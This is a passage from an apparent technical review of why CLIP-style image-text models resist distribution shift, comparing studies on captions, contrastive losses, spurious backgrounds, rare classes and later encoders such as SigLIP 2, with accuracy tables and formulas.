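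They then fitted linear probes on 12 other datasets, including aircraft, flowers, food and pets. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, after training on Conceptual Captions, which contains web images with filtered descriptions, and on YFCC, whose text is unfiltered.

| Training images | Conceptual Captions: SimCLR | Conceptual Captions: CLIP | YFCC: SimCLR | YFCC: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
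| 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 34.7 |
| 200,000 | 55.3 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 |
| 500,000 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| 2 million | 54.5 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 63.9 |

With few training images, captions made the encoder worse. With 2 million, CLIP was 9 to 11 points ahead of SimCLR, which uses only images and had gained nothing from the extra ones. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that adding captions can help an encoder more than adding any number of images. That claim is too strong for image-only training in general, because Fan and colleagues trained much larger image-only encoders that caught up with CLIP at answering questions about images.

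The type of caption also mattered. Replacing the text for the same 100,000 YFCC images with captions from BLIP, a captioning model, raised CLIP's average from 34.7% to 54.8%. BLIP's captions describe what is visible in the picture, which Flickr users' captions rarely do. On Conceptual Captions, where the text was already descriptive, BLIP's captions added only 0.6 points.

Varied wording was a disadvantage when each image had only one caption. The researchers tested this on COCO, a set of about 120,000 photographs for which paid annotators wrote five captions each:

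- With one human caption per image, CLIP averaged 57.5%, compared with 56.0% for SimCLR.
- With an artificial caption that listed every labelled object and always used the same word for it, CLIP averaged 59.2%.
- With artificial captions that left out objects and used random synonyms, it averaged 56.6%.
- With all five human captions, sampled at random during training, it averaged 61.3%.

Using a language model to paraphrase one human caption five ways gave 58.9%, which captured a little over a third of the gain from using five human captions. A simple filter that kept only COCO-like captions raised the average for 500,000 YFCC images from 58.8% to 60.4%.

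These experiments show that captions affect what an encoder learns even when the images stay the same, although some of the gain from BLIP may come from what it learned from its own training data. They don't show that captions change effective robustness, because each probe was trained on labelled images from the dataset it was tested on, and a generally better encoder could score higher on all 12 datasets while staying on the same robustness trend. Santurkar and colleagues describe their study as complementary to that of Fang and colleagues.

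### A theory of how captions could make a model robust

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) disagree more directly with the data explanation. They prove that, in a simplified setting, contrastive training on captions gives a more robust model than training on labels for the same images.

Suppose most training pictures of cows show them on grass. Cows vary a lot in appearance, while grass looks much the same everywhere, so a label-trained classifier may find grass the easier clue. In the simplified setting, each image has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features:

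core = y + noise with standard deviation σ

background = a + a very small amount of noise

In training, a equals y for a fraction p of the images, with p close to 1. In the test images, a is random, so the background gives no information about the label.

Contrastive training weights the features by how strongly they vary together in images and captions. If the captions describe everything in the images, the score for class y′ is approximately

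y′ · [ (1 + σ²) · core + (2p − 1) · background ]

The σ² comes from what Xue and colleagues call intra-class contrasting. The model has to match each cow image with its own caption rather than another cow's, so it must learn how cows differ. Training on labels doesn't require this, because every cow has the same label.

With σ = 1 and p close to 1, the core feature has a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. If the background is misleading, the correct class has an average score of 2 − 1 = 1, with a standard deviation of 2, so the model is right 69% of the time. If the background is helpful, the average is 3 and the model is right 93% of the time. Its accuracy on the test images is about 81%, close to the best possible 84%.

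A label-trained model scores at most 67% on the same test, and at most 33% when the background is misleading. Yet on images like those in training, it scores about 99% and the contrastive model about 93%. Higher ordinary accuracy therefore can't explain the contrastive model's lead on the test, so the contrastive model is more robust in Taori and colleagues' sense.

The result depends on detailed captions. If captions describe a cow's individual appearance only a fraction π of the time, the weight of the core feature falls to 1 + πσ². At π = 0 the two features have equal weight, and the model does no better than chance on images with misleading backgrounds. Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference.

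The other proposed mechanism is inter-class feature sharing. Most pictures labelled "tree" may show green leaves, while pictures of wolves sometimes have bare trees in the background. A caption that mentions those trees helps the model separate "tree" from "green", but the label "wolf" gives no information about them.

Xue and colleagues model this with 2m classes. The misleading feature is α times as strong as the core feature, and features that appear incidentally in other classes have β times their normal strength. If captions mention each incidental feature with probability π, the contrastive model reaches 100% accuracy under shift when

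π > ( (1 + β)α² − 1 + β ) / ( (1 − β)β²(m − 1) )

and at most 50% when π is below this threshold. This can be a demanding condition. With α = 10 and β = 1/3, an example in which label training reaches at most 60%, the formula requires almost 3,600 classes even if captions mention everything. If they mention half of the incidental features, it requires about twice as many.

### Testing the theory

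The proofs assume linear encoders and a simplified loss, so Xue and colleagues also trained neural networks. One task was to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had blue backgrounds and 99.5% of the high digits had red ones, but the colours in the test images were random. The researchers simulated the captions as lists of numbers.

Contrastive training beat label training on the test images when the captions specified the exact digit. Less specific captions reduced this advantage, but the exact shade of the background hardly mattered. This agrees with the theory, but a caption that gives the exact digit also contains more information than a label that only separates low digits from high ones. A classifier trained to recognise all ten digits would have been a fairer comparison.

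The researchers then trained models on COCO and a labelled part of Conceptual Captions, and tested them on ImageNet and the usual five shifted sets. Among models with equal accuracy on images from the training source, those trained on captions did better on the ImageNet sets than those trained on labels. Replacing the captions with labels reduced this advantage.

In their main comparison, Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of OpenAI's frozen CLIP encoders, so all the models used visual features learned from OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs, not from these images. This may explain why the result seems to contradict those on ImageNet-Captions. The experiment is closer to OpenAI's comparison of zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe, in which fitting a classifier to labels also reduced robustness.

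The reference accuracy wasn't ImageNet accuracy either. The caption-trained models scored lower than the label-trained models on the reference images but about the same on the ImageNet sets, so their advantage depends on the choice of reference.

Xue and colleagues did train the encoders from scratch. When they changed CLIP's loss so that it no longer pushed an image away from the captions of other images in the same class, the models became less robust. This is better evidence that intra-class contrasting improves robustness, because the images and captions stayed the same. However, the experiment compared two contrastive models trained on small datasets, and doesn't show that either is more robust than a label-trained model at equal ImageNet accuracy.

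### Do trained CLIP models avoid misleading clues?

If the theory describes real CLIP models, they should rely less on backgrounds than ImageNet models do. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual test sets test this poorly, because their designers typically chose images to expose the misleading clues that ImageNet models use.

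Wang, Lin and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a dataset of photographs of animals against common backgrounds and against plausible but unusual ones. CLIP models with various encoders and training sets were clearly less accurate on the unusual backgrounds, while the accuracy of ImageNet models changed little. Wang, Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that CLIP's objective adds no robustness, whereas Xue and colleagues conclude that it does.

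Backgrounds may not be the main reason for the lower accuracy. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes it mostly to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar classes. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also concludes that backgrounds alone can't explain the gaps for some models, including one trained on DataComp. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP is more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse at handling ambiguous class names and text in images.

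The CounterAnimal results make it hard to claim that CLIP's loss generally prevents shortcuts. They don't isolate the effect of the loss, though, because the CLIP and ImageNet models learned from different images.

*Language Plays a Pivotal Role in the Object-Attribute Compositional Generalization of CLIP* (2024) tests whether models can identify new combinations of objects and attributes, using a dataset called ImageNet-AO. Language could well help with this without changing how much accuracy a model keeps on sketches or oddly angled photographs.

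### Rare classes

Web datasets contain far more pictures of some things than of others. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* found that this imbalance affects CLIP less than label-trained classifiers. It measured this by correlating each class's frequency in the training data with the model's accuracy on that class and with how often the model predicted it.

Part of the explanation has nothing to do with language. An ordinary ImageNet classifier compares all 1,000 classes at every training step, but CLIP compares only the texts in the current batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600 different classes, and these change from batch to batch. When the correct class is rare, many of the common classes that would compete with it are absent.

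The researchers gave label-trained classifiers the same advantage by using the loss

L = −log( exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) )

where s_y is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over a small random set of classes that includes it. These classifiers became about as robust to imbalance as CLIP models trained on captions containing only the class name. Sets of about 100 classes worked best. The same idea helped DINO. On an imbalanced web dataset, sampling 16,384 of its 65,536 unnamed categories at each step made its features more useful for other tasks.

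Descriptive captions gave a further benefit and also raised accuracy. Short captions gave results similar to class-name templates, so the richer text seems to have added a benefit beyond that of the changing set of classes.

None of this measures accuracy on shifted images, but imbalance could have affected earlier comparisons of captions and labels. Fang and colleagues had to correct for it in their YFCC experiment, and it may partly explain why the cross-entropy classifiers Feuer and colleagues trained on YFCC were less robust than CLIP. Retraining those classifiers with random sets of classes would be a simple way to test this.

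### Adding language to a label-trained classifier

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of using language without captioned images or a contrastive loss. Both methods used a frozen language model.

Explicit guidance uses a written description of each class. For a batch of N images, it calculates how similar the image embeddings are to one another (the matrix Sᵥ) and how similar the corresponding class descriptions are (Sₗ). The training loss is

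L = L_labels + (λ/N²) ‖Sᵥ − Sₗ‖²

so images from classes with similar descriptions should get similar embeddings. Implicit guidance uses no descriptions. It passes the image features through part of a language model on their way to the classifier.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The first three columns are for models trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Skewed-CelebA tests gender classification after training on faces in which hair colour is a misleading clue, and Waterbirds tests bird classification after training on images in which the background is a misleading clue.

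| Training | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Skewed-CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 58.7 | 10.6 | 1.9 | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| Explicit guidance | 65.6 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 72.1 | 64.3 |
| Implicit guidance | 60.0 | 12.1 | 2.4 | 75.9 | 65.2 |

Explicit guidance helped most on ordinary images, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, while implicit guidance was better on the two tests with misleading clues. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, explicit guidance added 9.1 points for a ResNet-50 but only 1.4 for a vision transformer.

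Much of the gain on ImageNet-R may reflect better recognition in general. With explicit guidance, the odds of a correct answer rose by about a third on TinyImageNet and by about a half on ImageNet-R. The larger rise on ImageNet-R could mean a small increase in effective robustness, but Gowda and colleagues did not fit a baseline trend that could confirm it. The scores on ImageNet-A are all too low to be very informative.

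It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the meaning of the text. On Skewed-CelebA, explicit guidance with deliberately mismatched descriptions still reached 68.9%, which kept about 70% of the gain from correctly matched ones. Skewed-CelebA has only two classes, so the descriptions provide little more than one number, their similarity to each other, and matching them correctly can't matter much. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the model did worse with mismatched descriptions than with labels alone.

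Implicit guidance still scored 70.9% on Skewed-CelebA when the language model's weights were shuffled, compared with 75.9% when they were intact. Gowda and colleagues did not report these checks for ImageNet-R.

A more powerful language model doesn't necessarily help. For explicit guidance, CLIP's own text encoder gave only 12.6% on ImageNet-R, less than the small text-only model in the table. *Data or Language Supervision* concludes that captions help CLIP make fine distinctions and read text, but it found no benefit from replacing CLIP's text encoder with Vicuna-7B, a large language model, and average accuracy on questions about images fell slightly.

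### Can both sides be right?

An experiment can contradict the data explanation only if it trains models on the same images, compares them at equal ImageNet accuracy and tests them on shifted images. None of these studies does all three. Fang and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet-Captions did, and captions gave no general advantage in robustness.

The evidence still supports two claims, though neither is about effective robustness. Captions can improve an encoder without any change in the images, as Santurkar and colleagues showed by replacing only the text. Contrastive training also handles rare classes better, though label-trained models can get the same benefit from a change to their loss.

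Xue and colleagues' theory remains a possible explanation for some of CLIP's robustness. It predicts that captions help only when they describe how objects vary and mention features that matter for other classes. ImageNet-Captions was a poor test of this because its text is untidy and its range of images is narrow. Captions might still make a model more robust when the images are varied and the text is detailed.

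To settle this, researchers would need several million varied web images, including renditions, with detailed human captions. Machine-written captions would be cheaper but could pass on knowledge from the captioning model's own training data. They could train the same encoder from scratch in three ways:

- On the full captions, with CLIP's loss.
- On captions reduced to the names of the objects, also with CLIP's loss.
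- On the same object names as labels, with cross-entropy over a random set of classes at each step.

Training each version on several amounts of data would give three trends on every shifted test set. If full captions gave a higher trend than object names, the descriptive language would be responsible. A difference between the two versions trained on object names would suggest that the loss or the text encoder was responsible. If all three versions followed the same trend, captions could still make models more accurate, but they would not explain CLIP's effective robustness.

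## Do the conclusions hold for later image-text models?

The experiments that identified training data as the main cause of CLIP's robustness date from 2022. Later encoders were trained on billions more image-text pairs, often with new losses and filters. They are still well above the baseline trend on the old test sets, and their data sources still seem to explain some of the differences between them. But the old sets have become easy, and results are less favorable on tests designed for web-trained models.

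### Scores of later encoders

Most of the scores below come from *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), which compared Google's SigLIP 2 encoders with earlier models, all used zero-shot. The Perception Encoder's scores come from the DINOv3 comparison, and MetaCLIP 2's come from Chuang and colleagues. The last column gives the difference in points between a model's ImageNetV2 accuracy and the accuracy expected from the formula of Recht and colleagues. The other scores are percentages, and dashes mark missing scores.

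| Model | Encoder | Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Above ImageNetV2 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | Base | 400 million private pairs | 68.3 | 61.9 | 55.3 | 6.3 |
| OpenCLIP | Base | LAION | 70.2 | 62.3 | 56.0 | 4.6 |
| MetaCLIP | Base | Common Crawl, selected by caption | 72.4 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 4.9 |
| DFN | Base | Common Crawl, selected by a trained filter | 76.2 | 68.2 | 63.2 | 3.8 |
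| SigLIP | Base | WebLI | 76.2 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 5.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Base | WebLI | 78.2 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | Large | 400 million private pairs | 75.5 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 5.4 |
| DFN | Large | Common Crawl, selected by a trained filter | 82.2 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 4.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Large | WebLI | 82.5 | 76.8 | 83.0 | 5.4 |
| Perception Encoder | Large | Meta's image-text data | 83.5 | – | 84.7 | – |
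| MetaCLIP 2 | Huge | Worldwide web pairs | 81.3 | – | – | – |
| SigLIP 2 | Giant | WebLI | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 5.7 |

WebLI has 10 billion images and 12 billion texts in 109 languages. For SigLIP 2, Tschannen and colleagues took 90% of the pairs from English web pages and trained on 40 billion examples. Outside researchers can't inspect WebLI. Chuang and colleagues say it derives from Google Image Search. Their own MetaCLIP 2 dataset has about 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them in English.

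Every model with an ImageNetV2 score is about 4 to 6 points above the trend. OpenAI's base model, the oldest and least accurate in the table, has the largest margin. On this test set, later models are much more accurate than OpenAI's but no more robust.

Their advantage on ObjectNet is much larger. A network that Goyal and colleagues trained only on ImageNet scored 82.9% on ImageNet and 44.7% on ObjectNet. The large SigLIP 2 model has almost the same ImageNet accuracy but scores 83.0% on ObjectNet. The ImageNet-only network scored about 72% on ImageNetV2, close to the formula's 71.8%, so the formula still works at this level of accuracy.

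Scores on some of the older test sets are now so high that they leave little room to tell models apart. The Perception Encoder reaches 95.2% on ImageNet-R, though domain contamination makes that score hard to interpret. The giant SigLIP 2 model is more accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the two scores are hard to compare because ObjectNet has fewer classes.

### Data or training recipe?

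The finished models in the table differ in several ways at once, but some have equal ImageNet accuracy. The base SigLIP and DFN models both score 76.2%, use the same type of image encoder and receive images at the same resolution. SigLIP is 1.3 points better on ImageNetV2 but 7.5 points better on ObjectNet. Nguyen and colleagues had found the same pattern among their six data sources, which differed on ObjectNet but not on ImageNetV2.

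The two models also have different losses, so the data may not explain the whole gap. One plausible cause of the gap is that DFN's creators tuned their filter on ImageNet. In their experiment, this tuning raised accuracy more on ImageNet than on ObjectNet.

Comparing SigLIP with SigLIP 2 gives a rough check on the effect of the training recipe, since both use WebLI and the same image architecture. SigLIP 2 keeps the sigmoid loss and adds a decoder that learns to write captions and locate the objects they mention. For the last 20% of training, the image encoder also learns to match a teacher's output when given only part of the image, much as in DINOv2.

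With an encoder of about 400 million parameters, SigLIP at a resolution of 384 pixels and SigLIP 2 at 224 pixels both score 83.2% on ImageNet, but SigLIP 2 scores 0.6 points higher on ImageNetV2 and 1.7 points higher on ObjectNet. The base encoders of SigLIP 2 have no such advantage over SigLIP base encoders of similar ImageNet accuracy. The new recipe therefore seems mostly to improve general accuracy, and its effect at equal ImageNet accuracy is much smaller than the gap between SigLIP and DFN. Even this effect could come from the data, because SigLIP 2's training data also has a different mix of languages and is filtered to reduce social bias.

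Finished models can also differ in less obvious ways. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that a larger text encoder can make zero-shot results worse. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), Bolya, Huang and colleagues found that the best visual embeddings are not at the output of their network, so testing only the final embedding may understate what an encoder has learned.

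Chuang and colleagues avoided many of these problems by keeping MetaCLIP 2 as close as possible to OpenAI's original design, so their experiments are better evidence about data than comparisons with SigLIP 2 or the Perception Encoder are. However, their main results are for ImageNet and multilingual tests, which measure accuracy rather than effective robustness.

### The choice of reference set

Effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues defined it, can overstate how robust web-trained models are, because it uses only ImageNet as a reference and these models did not train on ImageNet.

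The linear model used earlier for data mixtures shows how this can happen. Suppose two data sources are equally close to the shifted test, with a cosine of 0.64, but have cosines of 0.98 and 0.80 with the reference test. If noise is equal everywhere, their slopes are 0.65 and 0.80. The second source looks more robust only because it is less similar to the reference test.

Shi and colleagues found this problem in real models. They built a second reference set from YFCC images by matching captions to ImageNet class names. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, CLIP models trained on YFCC looked more robust than ImageNet classifiers, but the order reversed when they plotted it against accuracy on the YFCC set.

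They therefore predicted accuracy under shift from both reference sets:

logit(β(x, y)) = a · logit(x) + b · logit(y) + c

where x is ImageNet accuracy and y is accuracy on images from the other training source. They fitted this to ImageNet classifiers, CLIP models and models trained on mixtures of the two sources. The table gives the average effective robustness of the CLIP models, in points.

| Shifted test set | YFCC models, one reference | YFCC models, two references | LAION models, one reference | LAION models, two references |
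|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.7 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.4 | 1.1 | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2.6 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

Shi and colleagues fitted the baseline to all the models, including CLIP, so their figures for one reference set are lower than those in other studies. The ImageNet classifiers therefore averaged −5.1 points in the comparison with LAION. The gap between the two kinds of model was 11 points with one reference set and almost zero with two.

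The result also held, though less exactly, for models left out of the fit. With two reference sets, the average effective robustness of public OpenCLIP models trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R, it fell only from 39.8 points to 7.5.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than ordinary classifiers once we account for both training distributions. This conclusion depends on what we want to measure. LAION contains many drawings, so the LAION reference set probably does too, and accuracy on it partly measures how well a model recognises drawings. Accounting for that ability removes the advantage the model gained from training on drawings. For classifying sketches, a LAION model is still much better than an ImageNet classifier of equal ImageNet accuracy.

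Both ways of measuring robustness are compatible with the data explanation. But the method that uses two reference sets needs images from each model's training source, so outside researchers can't apply it properly to models trained on private data, such as OpenAI's CLIP and SigLIP 2.

### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

Wang, Lin and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a dataset of animal photographs, to expose weaknesses in CLIP. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones by hand and labelled the backgrounds. They then tested a ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds.

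For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background went into the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background went into the hard group. The easy group has 7,174 photographs and the hard group has 5,926. The selection model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

The table gives results for other models, in per cent, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers.

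| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
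| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

CLIP has lost its large advantage over ImageNet models here, but it is only modestly behind them when we compare models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. On the hard group, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is level with VGG-11, and the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B is level with the ResNet-50. The DFN model is 4.4 points behind the ImageNet ViT-B/16.

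The way the photographs were chosen also put CLIP at a disadvantage, much as ImageNet-A's filtering disadvantaged the ResNet-50. A dataset built from an ImageNet model's mistakes might well reverse the ranking.

Larger models and better-filtered data both reduced the drop. Much of this improvement comes with higher general accuracy. For example, the ViT-B/16 trained on DFN's data scores almost the same as OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 on both groups. *From What to How* also found that larger CLIP models were better at telling true members of a class from misleading images.

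The first three rows of the table are better evidence about the effect of data, because the models have the same encoder and the same accuracy on easy photographs. Five times as much LAION data raised accuracy on the hard group by 1 point, while OpenAI's data raised it by more than 4 points. Some of OpenAI's lead may come from the selection, which used a LAION model. *Concept Regions Matter* also traces misleading clues to the training data. It suggests that CLIP associates railway tracks with trains because the two often appear together.

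Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of CLIP's loss separately by fine-tuning CLIP models on images of nine classes. In each class, 80% of the images had the same background colour, and the researchers changed the colours for the test. Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary classification, whether or not the captions mentioned the colour. Because the models had already been pretrained, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the loss during pretraining.

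Their theorem uses almost the same simplified setting as Xue and colleagues, who had concluded that contrastive training helps. The main difference is that the background is a stronger clue. If μ is its strength relative to the object and σ is how much the object varies, CLIP's accuracy on misleading backgrounds is approximately

Φ( (σ² + 2 − 2μ) / (σ(1 + σ²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the background itself hardly varies. With σ = 1, this gives 69% at μ = 1, as in the earlier example from Xue and colleagues, but 50% at μ = 1.5 and 31% at μ = 2. The two results are therefore compatible. Contrastive training can protect a model from a weak misleading clue and still fail when the clue is strong.

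### Distortions that are rare on the web

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tests robustness to synthetic changes, so its results should be considered separately from those on natural shifts. The researchers found that the noise, blur and compression in ImageNet-C, an older synthetic benchmark, are common in LAION's images. They created six stranger distortions, each at five strengths. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another redraws it as short vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers.

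The benchmark has 273 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. In a laboratory test, 19 people also saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table gives selected scores in per cent. All the image classifiers were fine-tuned on ImageNet, so none is zero-shot.

| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 30 million images from several datasets | 89.8 | 67.5 |
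| ViT-H/14 | CLIP, LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, OpenAI | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | Not public | – | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not public | – | 50.2 |
| Best human | – | – | 55.2 |
| Average human | – | – | 47.0 |

Larger models did better on LAION-C, and the best ones beat the best human. Pretraining on captioned web images had no clear advantage of its own. The ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION scores 10.7 points lower on LAION-C than the ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their ImageNet accuracy is the same. The ViT-B/32's coarser image patches may explain some of the gap, so the comparison is only suggestive.

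Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the ViT-H/14 on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same distortions. Its average score rose from 57% to 88%. This fits the evidence on renditions, where training on the right kind of image made a very large difference.

It is harder to prove that LAION-C is unfamiliar to web-trained models. As evidence, Li and colleagues cite its difficulty and its greater distance from LAION in a CLIP model's embeddings. But a distortion can be difficult because it destroys information, even if the model has trained on similar pictures.

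### Models that answer questions about images

Multimodal language models connect an image encoder, often one trained like CLIP, to a language model that writes answers. In an early test on natural shift, Wang, Lin and colleagues gave two such models 20 possible answers for each CounterAnimal photograph. LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.1% on the easy group and 30.1% on the hard one, a relative drop of a quarter, and MiniGPT-4 scored 48.0% and 39.7%. These drops are smaller in percentage points than those of most CLIP models, but both models start from much lower accuracy.

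In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on ImageNet-A. SigLIP 2 was the most robust family overall for zero-shot classification. CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP models.

The same study used GPT-4o to write questions and answers about ImageNet-A's photographs. It tested the questions on systems including BLIP-2 and PaLiGemma 2, which joins a SigLIP encoder to Google's Gemma 2 language model. PaLiGemma 2 was comparatively stable across the study's question sets, but the sets also included deliberate attacks, so the overall ranking is weak evidence about natural shifts. Errors in GPT-4o's answers could also affect the scores.

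Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) ran a larger evaluation, *VLM-RobustBench*, which covers only synthetic corruptions. They applied 133 combinations of alteration and strength to the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. On MMBench, the more visual of the two sets, a strong change in brightness lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, while a mild glass-like blur lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging or warping the image could lower accuracy by up to 34 points.

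Larger models were not reliably more robust. The worst drop on MMBench was 26.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 29.4 for the 30-billion-parameter version.

These tests also have a problem that image classification doesn't, because a model can keep part of its score when it can't make sense of the picture. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with the images and about 40% without them. Saxena and colleagues correct for this by dividing each drop in accuracy by the accuracy that the images add. By that measure, the worst alteration removed 26.3 of the 48.2 points that the images added, or 55%.

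The models in these evaluations differ in training data, training objective and language model, so none of the evaluations separates the effect of the data from that of the objective. Fan and colleagues came closer with their matched CLIP and Web-DINO encoders, but did not test the question-answering systems built on them under distribution shift.
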